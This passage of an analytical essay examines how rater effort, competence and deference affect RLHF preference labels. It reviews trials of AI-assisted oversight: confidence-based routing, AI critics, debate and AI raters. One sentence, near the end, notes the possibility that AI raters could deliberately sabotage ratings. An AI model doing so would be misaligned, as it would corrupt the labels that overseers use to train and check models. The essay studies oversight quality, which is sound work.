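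The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no results. Most of the evidence that the work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, where people view violent or abusive material all day, rather than from comparing chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure, but testing this requires records that only companies have.

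The framework is still useful for thinking about disengagement, because the choices of tired or bored raters could also drift in the same direction. An auditor with the right records could check whether raters choose the longer answer more often late in a shift, after adjusting for topic and model. A drift that began on the day a company raised its quota would be better evidence of disengagement than low agreement is.

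Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain why a large workforce may provide less information than its size suggests. Raters who share a vendor, guidelines and working conditions may make similar judgments for reasons unrelated to the item. Suppose 1,000 raters each give one label and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by

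1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real figure for preference raters.

### A rule against skipping

In December 2024, TechCrunch described new guidelines for GlobalLogic contractors who rated responses from Google's Gemini. Raters could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, for instance in programming or mathematics. The new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. Techzine covered the same rule. Raters could still skip if a prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required special consent.

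Google replied that raters judge style, format and other qualities as well as content. It added that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems are working.

The first part of the reply is reasonable. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about warfarin is readable and addresses the question, and an unrestricted right to skip also lets raters avoid anything long or tedious. But a rater who has judged only the readable parts may still have to give an overall score, and might score answer A highly because it is tidier. The note would solve much of this if the people using the scores read it and disregarded the accuracy score, but the reports don't show whether they did.

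If the second part of the reply is accurate and Google used these ratings only for measurement, uninformed ratings made under the rule would not have trained Gemini to sound confident. They could still have misled Google about which version was better, and so influenced which one it released.

Raters have also complained about time limits. *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated* (Bloomberg, 2023) reported that contractors had as little as three minutes for some tasks on Bard, Gemini's predecessor. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) describes a GlobalLogic rater whose time limit for responses of around 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15, and who began to doubt the quality of her work.

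Reading two 500-word responses takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. A 15-minute limit leaves 11 minutes to check them, which is enough to look up a drug interaction but perhaps not to work out the right dose. A rater given three minutes couldn't finish reading. Apparent disengagement in the labels might therefore come from conscientious raters running out of time.

Leaked guidelines are good evidence that a rule existed, as raters' accounts are that at least some people worked under a certain limit and felt that it harmed their work. The accounts are more persuasive when people at different contractors describe the same pressure. But these accounts don't show how common the experience was, because unhappy workers may be more likely to contact a journalist, while others keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Raters also usually can't say whether a rushed label was wrong or what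 happened to the model afterwards.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

As the first warfarin example illustrated, bad labels do more damage when they point the same way. A more general version of that calculation shows when they reverse a ranking. Suppose that 80% of attentive raters prefer the correct answer. A share f of all raters has stopped paying attention, and these raters choose the correct answer with probability q. The share of labels that favour the correct answer is

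0.8 × (1 − f) + q × f

If 40% of all raters guess, q is 0.5 and 68% of the labels still favour the correct answer. The reward model's fitted gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75 in favour of the correct one. If the same 40% instead pick the wrong answer because it sounds more confident, q is 0, only 48% of the labels favour the correct answer, and the gap becomes 0.08 in favour of the wrong one.

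Guessing can never reverse the ranking in this calculation because coin flips only pull the share towards 50%. Raters who defer to the wrong answer do reverse it once they exceed 37.5% of the total.

Collecting more labels reduces the errors caused by guessing but increases those caused by deference. The table shows the probability that a majority of independent raters chooses the correct answer.

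| Labels | 40% of raters guess | 40% pick the confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 5 | 81% | 46% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Virtually 100% | 10% |

A majority vote converges on the answer most labels favour. When raters guess, this is still the correct answer, but the employer needs roughly four times as many labels as with attentive raters to be equally sure of it. If 52% of labels favour the wrong answer, collecting more labels makes the employer more confident in that answer.

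Developers rarely collect 1,000 labels on one item, but the same reasoning applies across many similar items if raters lean towards the polished answer on all of them.

The threshold of 37.5% depends on how competent the attentive raters are. If a share a of them prefer the correct answer, the ranking reverses once the deferential share exceeds

1 − 1/(2a)

When a is 90%, more than 44% of raters must defer to reverse the ranking, but when a is 60%, just under 17%, or about one in six, is enough. A little deference on items that stretch everyone's competence can therefore do as much harm as a lot of deference on easier items.

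Checking raters against the majority could then make matters worse. An employer that dismissed raters who often disagreed with the majority would first lose those who noticed the errors. Giving more weight in training to items on which raters agree worked well for Kaufmann and colleagues, but it would be risky here for the same reason.

Guessing can do harm even with unlimited labels, because a reward model weighs several features at once. Suppose it has learned from other items to give polish a weight of 1.0. With attentive raters, it gives correctness a weight of 1.39, so a plain correct answer scores higher than a polished wrong one. If raters guess whenever correctness is hard to judge, that weight might be only 0.75, and the polished wrong answer would score higher. More labels would only make the 0.75 estimate more precise, so an employer would have to find out where raters were guessing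 and give those items to someone else.

In one of Anthropic's early tests, a reward model made such a mistake on a question about how US presidential elections work. It strongly preferred a detailed explanation that got the number of electors wrong over a response that admitted not knowing and suggested a search. Its three most confident mistakes in that test were all of this type. Unfamiliar text may have contributed more to the mistake than raters' habits did, because researchers had written the misleading explanation by hand and the reward model had learned only from responses by AI models.

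Some raters are probably attentive, while others guess or defer, and the same person may do all three in one afternoon. The experiments by Wen and colleagues make the reversal plausible, since their readers misjudged more than half of the answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Most datasets don't record enough about each label for an auditor to find out how often this happens in training data.

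### What public datasets leave out

Most public preference datasets contain a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing data that their tests require. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, by contrast, say that timestamps are often available, but that datasets don't reliably identify raters and usually omit workloads, breaks and records of who received which task.

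| Missing record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for each rater | Whether a few people or nearly everyone gave the doubtful labels, and whether the same person would choose again the same way |
| Start and finish times | Whether choices drift during a shift or change when the employer alters a quota |
| Skipped items and the reasons given | Which topics raters felt unable to judge, and what happened to those items next |
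| The rater's training, by subject | Whether anyone who judged a medical answer knew any medicine |

MultiPref comes closest to filling the gaps. It identifies its 227 raters by code, records the time they spent and gives each pair two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers can therefore look for items on which the crowdworkers agree with each other but not with the experts. Shared deference would probably produce this pattern, but a difference in taste could too, so someone would still have to check which group was right.

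Companies have reasons to withhold such records. Detailed logs can reveal a rater's identity even without a name, and competitors could use a list of the topics that raters skip to find where a model's training data is weak. Companies could still run the same audits privately. The notes that GlobalLogic's raters had to write when a prompt was beyond them would be a good place to start, because they identify labels from people who said they couldn't fully judge the answer.

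## Trials of AI assistance for raters

A rater who can't tell whether an antibiotic interacts with warfarin could get help from another AI, which is the basic idea of scalable oversight. The assistant might raise the rater's competence by finding a drug leaflet that settles the question. It might also declare answer A correct, which would give the rater something new to defer to. In trials at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, people judged AI outputs with an AI's help, so the results apply directly to assisted rating. Experiments on AI debate apply less directly, because most asked people to judge claims or answer questions.

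### Splitting the work between people and an AI

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed trial, using the fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. People recruited on Prolific judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each one, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

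The researchers also trained an AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs with that verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 30 usable runs produced a verdict of "accurate", the confidence was 67%.

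The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

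These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, 111 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were among sentences the AI was confident about, which no person would see under this arrangement. Routing sends people to the items where they help most, but even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Routing might also increase effort. In Yin and colleagues' model, when raters are paid for accuracy, their effort rises in proportion to the AI's error rate. That rate was 12.3% across all sentences and 39.5% on the uncertain ones, so under this model a rater who knew both rates would try about three times as hard on the uncertain sentences.

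### What the assistant shows

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, while the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows how often raters in five of the groups were right about the 280 uncertain sentences.

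| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

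(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more likely to agree with it, but no better at telling when it was right. Unaided raters reached the AI's verdict on 71% of the sentences where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong, a gap of about 33 percentage points. When raters saw the reasoning and verdict, the figures were 86% and 55%, a gap of 31 points. Showing them search results and quotations without a verdict widened the gap to 43 points, which looks like a real gain in competence. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful evidence even when its verdict was wrong.

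The harm from the fuller display is better established than the benefit of the evidence. The drop in raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong was far too large to be due to chance. The overall improvement with evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but evidence was the best of nine displays. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least one would differ this much from the unaided group. The evidence group's lead over the group that also saw the reasoning and verdict could also be due to chance.

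Every kind of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Raters also tended to take longer when the display included a confidence score. Even the groups that accepted more of the AI's mistakes took longer, so time spent was a poor measure of care, as it was with the circuit-board inspectors. Some of the extra time presumably went into reading the AI's text.

The accuracy bonus slowed raters down but had no clear effect on overall accuracy. If they were slower because they were checking more, competence was probably the main limit on their accuracy. However, raters earned the bonus only if they got at least 80% right, which was well above the average score, and those who thought this was out of reach had little reason to try.

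Raters could also answer "Can't confidently assess", but Jain and colleagues don't report how often they did. The trial therefore can't show whether the AI's verdict made raters abstain less often, as AI advice did in the film experiments.

### Practice worked as well as the best display

In a further round, several people who could see the search results and quotations judged each uncertain sentence. Their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the trial.

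The AI's evidence may explain only part of the difference. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some raters had already practised the task. The unaided raters who produced the 89.3% figure were new to the study.

A later round supports this explanation. Unaided individuals from the same pool scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3%, a gain about as large as the evidence had produced. Routing with their unaided majority votes gave 90.3%, and showing raters the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

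Practised raters can probably find good evidence themselves, and they lose more accuracy by deferring to the AI. The AI was right about 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so a rater who would otherwise score 67.3% loses about seven percentage points by always adopting its verdict, and one who would score 74.1% loses nearly 14.

It's unclear how much of the raters' improvement came from skill. Weaker or less interested people may have dropped out between rounds. Some of the improvement may also have come from greater effort, since the pace of work fell from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 in the last. However, three of the last round's four groups had AI material to read, which may have slowed them down.

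### An AI that looks for mistakes

An assistant can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such assistant, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

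The critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code. This suggests that the raters missed a lot, but it doesn't show whether they lacked effort or competence.

Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones. They therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is valuable because an invented bug can lead a rater to mark down a correct program. But bug counts don't measure how carefully the contractors read the code, because contractors who checked only the critic's complaints would also catch roughly the same bugs as the critic and reject some of the invented ones.

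A specific complaint from an AI critic makes a rater's job easier in a way that a verdict doesn't. A programmer who would never have noticed a faulty line may be able to confirm the fault in a minute once somebody points to it. But raters may then stop looking anywhere else. To detect this, an employer could hide some of the critic's correct complaints and compare how many of those bugs are found by raters with the critic and by raters without one.

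### Judging a debate

In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. The judge also can't simply trust the AI, because the two AIs disagree.

In Jain and colleagues' trial, raters who saw two opposing outputs did not over-rely on either, but were no more accurate than unaided raters. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers acknowledge that so much text could have led raters to disengage. The trial also tested a weak version of debate, since nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and neither side replied to the other.

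Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and conclude that debate helps when the AIs know something the judge doesn't, and otherwise offers little benefit. Extra turns of debate made no further difference. This is moderately encouraging for outputs beyond a rater's competence, because the rater then knows less than the AIs.

Debate looks better when compared with a single AI adviser that argues for one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19, with judges from Prolific who held either mainstream or sceptical views. The paper reports that debate led to more accurate judgments and confidence that better matched accuracy. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 65.5% when the adviser argued for their initial opinion and 52.6% when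 it argued against.

Some of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from the harm that one-sided advice does. Comparing debate with no help is a stricter test, and the DeepMind version of debate did not outperform no help.

Researchers sometimes test debate with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people can use a debate to correct themselves, while weaker models can't. If this holds, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps raters.

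Judges' accuracy and confidence don't measure their effort. A judge who weighs both arguments can reach the same verdict as one who picks the debater who sounds more assured. An experimenter could test whether judges rely on tone by swapping the two debaters' tones while keeping their evidence the same.

### Replacing people with AI raters

An employer could also replace raters with an AI. AI raters don't get bored or hurry to meet a quota, and on the DeepMind sentences the AI beat the average person by more than 12 percentage points. But trained people could look up the answers for those sentences, and many of the items that companies still send to people have no answers to look up.

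In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with "strong" confidence.

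Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies agreement on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. According to Baig and colleagues, the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Some models' preferences also changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. An AI rater can therefore use shortcuts too, and it may use them on every item.

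Fable 5 scored only 48% on its lowest reasoning setting, so a company that uses that setting to save money on computing could get an AI that performs like a hurried rater.

The human standard in *TASTE* is unusually demanding, though. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only for judgments made with strong confidence, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models could not discuss their judgments, and one of the authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

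An employer who used Fable 5 in place of experts working alone might therefore lose very little, because the experts' labels would also be nearly random. The test measures agreement with experts' opinions, not whether the proposed research would succeed.

Jain and colleagues add two reasons to keep people involved. The first is that AI raters might one day deliberately sabotage the ratings. The second is that employers would still need human judgments to train and evaluate the AI raters, so replacing human raters could move the problem to whoever checks the AI.

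### Which remedy treats which cause

The table shows what each of the main remedies does for low effort and for low competence.

| Remedy | Effect on low effort | Effect on low competence |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by AI confidence | Gives raters items where checking is more likely to matter | Helps where people outperform the AI |
| Expert raters | No direct effect | Raises competence if expertise settles the question |
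| Judging before seeing advice | Makes raters consider the item first | None |
| Smaller subtasks | Makes each check quicker | Helps if the rater can judge the parts |
| Permitted abstention | Can reduce guessing, but also lets raters avoid work | Identifies items for somebody else |
| Sentinel items | Give raters a reason to check | None |

Making people judge an item before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, according to research by Buçinca and colleagues that Jain and colleagues cite. But a first judgment does little for a rater who cannot tell whether a warfarin dose is right, since they have no reason to stick to their guess once an AI disagrees. The employer can still use it to compare the rater's labels from before and after the advice. If raters switch to the AI's verdict as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, the advice is making them defer to the AI.

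There is better evidence for giving the AI smaller subtasks. Jain and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the AI completes part of a task instead of all of it. The evidence display divides the work this way, with the AI searching and the person judging. For the warfarin item, an assistant could quote the interaction warning from the drug's leaflet, and a rater without medical training could then see that answer A contradicts it. However, someone who checks an answer one sentence at a time may miss a weekly total that doesn't match the daily doses.

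Using expert raters to remedy low competence doesn't guarantee reliable labels, as the *TASTE* researchers' initial agreement of 53% shows. Discussion helped only when people ended up strongly confident. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix quickly, while others were about whether a technique would work. For easier items, training ordinary raters may be a cheaper alternative to hiring experts, given how much the DeepMind raters improved.

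The confidence ratings in *TASTE* also suggest what letting raters abstain could do. After discussion, researchers' strongly confident preferences agreed with those of other researchers 68% of the time, compared with only 42% for moderately confident ones. Keeping only the strongly confident preferences would remove much of the noise, but also more than four fifths of the labels. The discarded items would include many of the hardest, so an employer would need to send them to someone better qualified or accept that nobody can judge them yet. Raters should probably have the option to abstain before they see any AI verdict, because advice makes people much less willing to say "I don't know".

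Sentinel items address only effort. To measure deference in assisted raters, an employer could plant wrong advice as well as wrong outputs. The employer would also need to give the same items to some raters who don't see the advice, because unaided raters make some of the same errors. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were wrong on about 55% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged, while unaided raters were wrong on 38.5% of them. Only the difference of about 16 points is due to the AI's advice.
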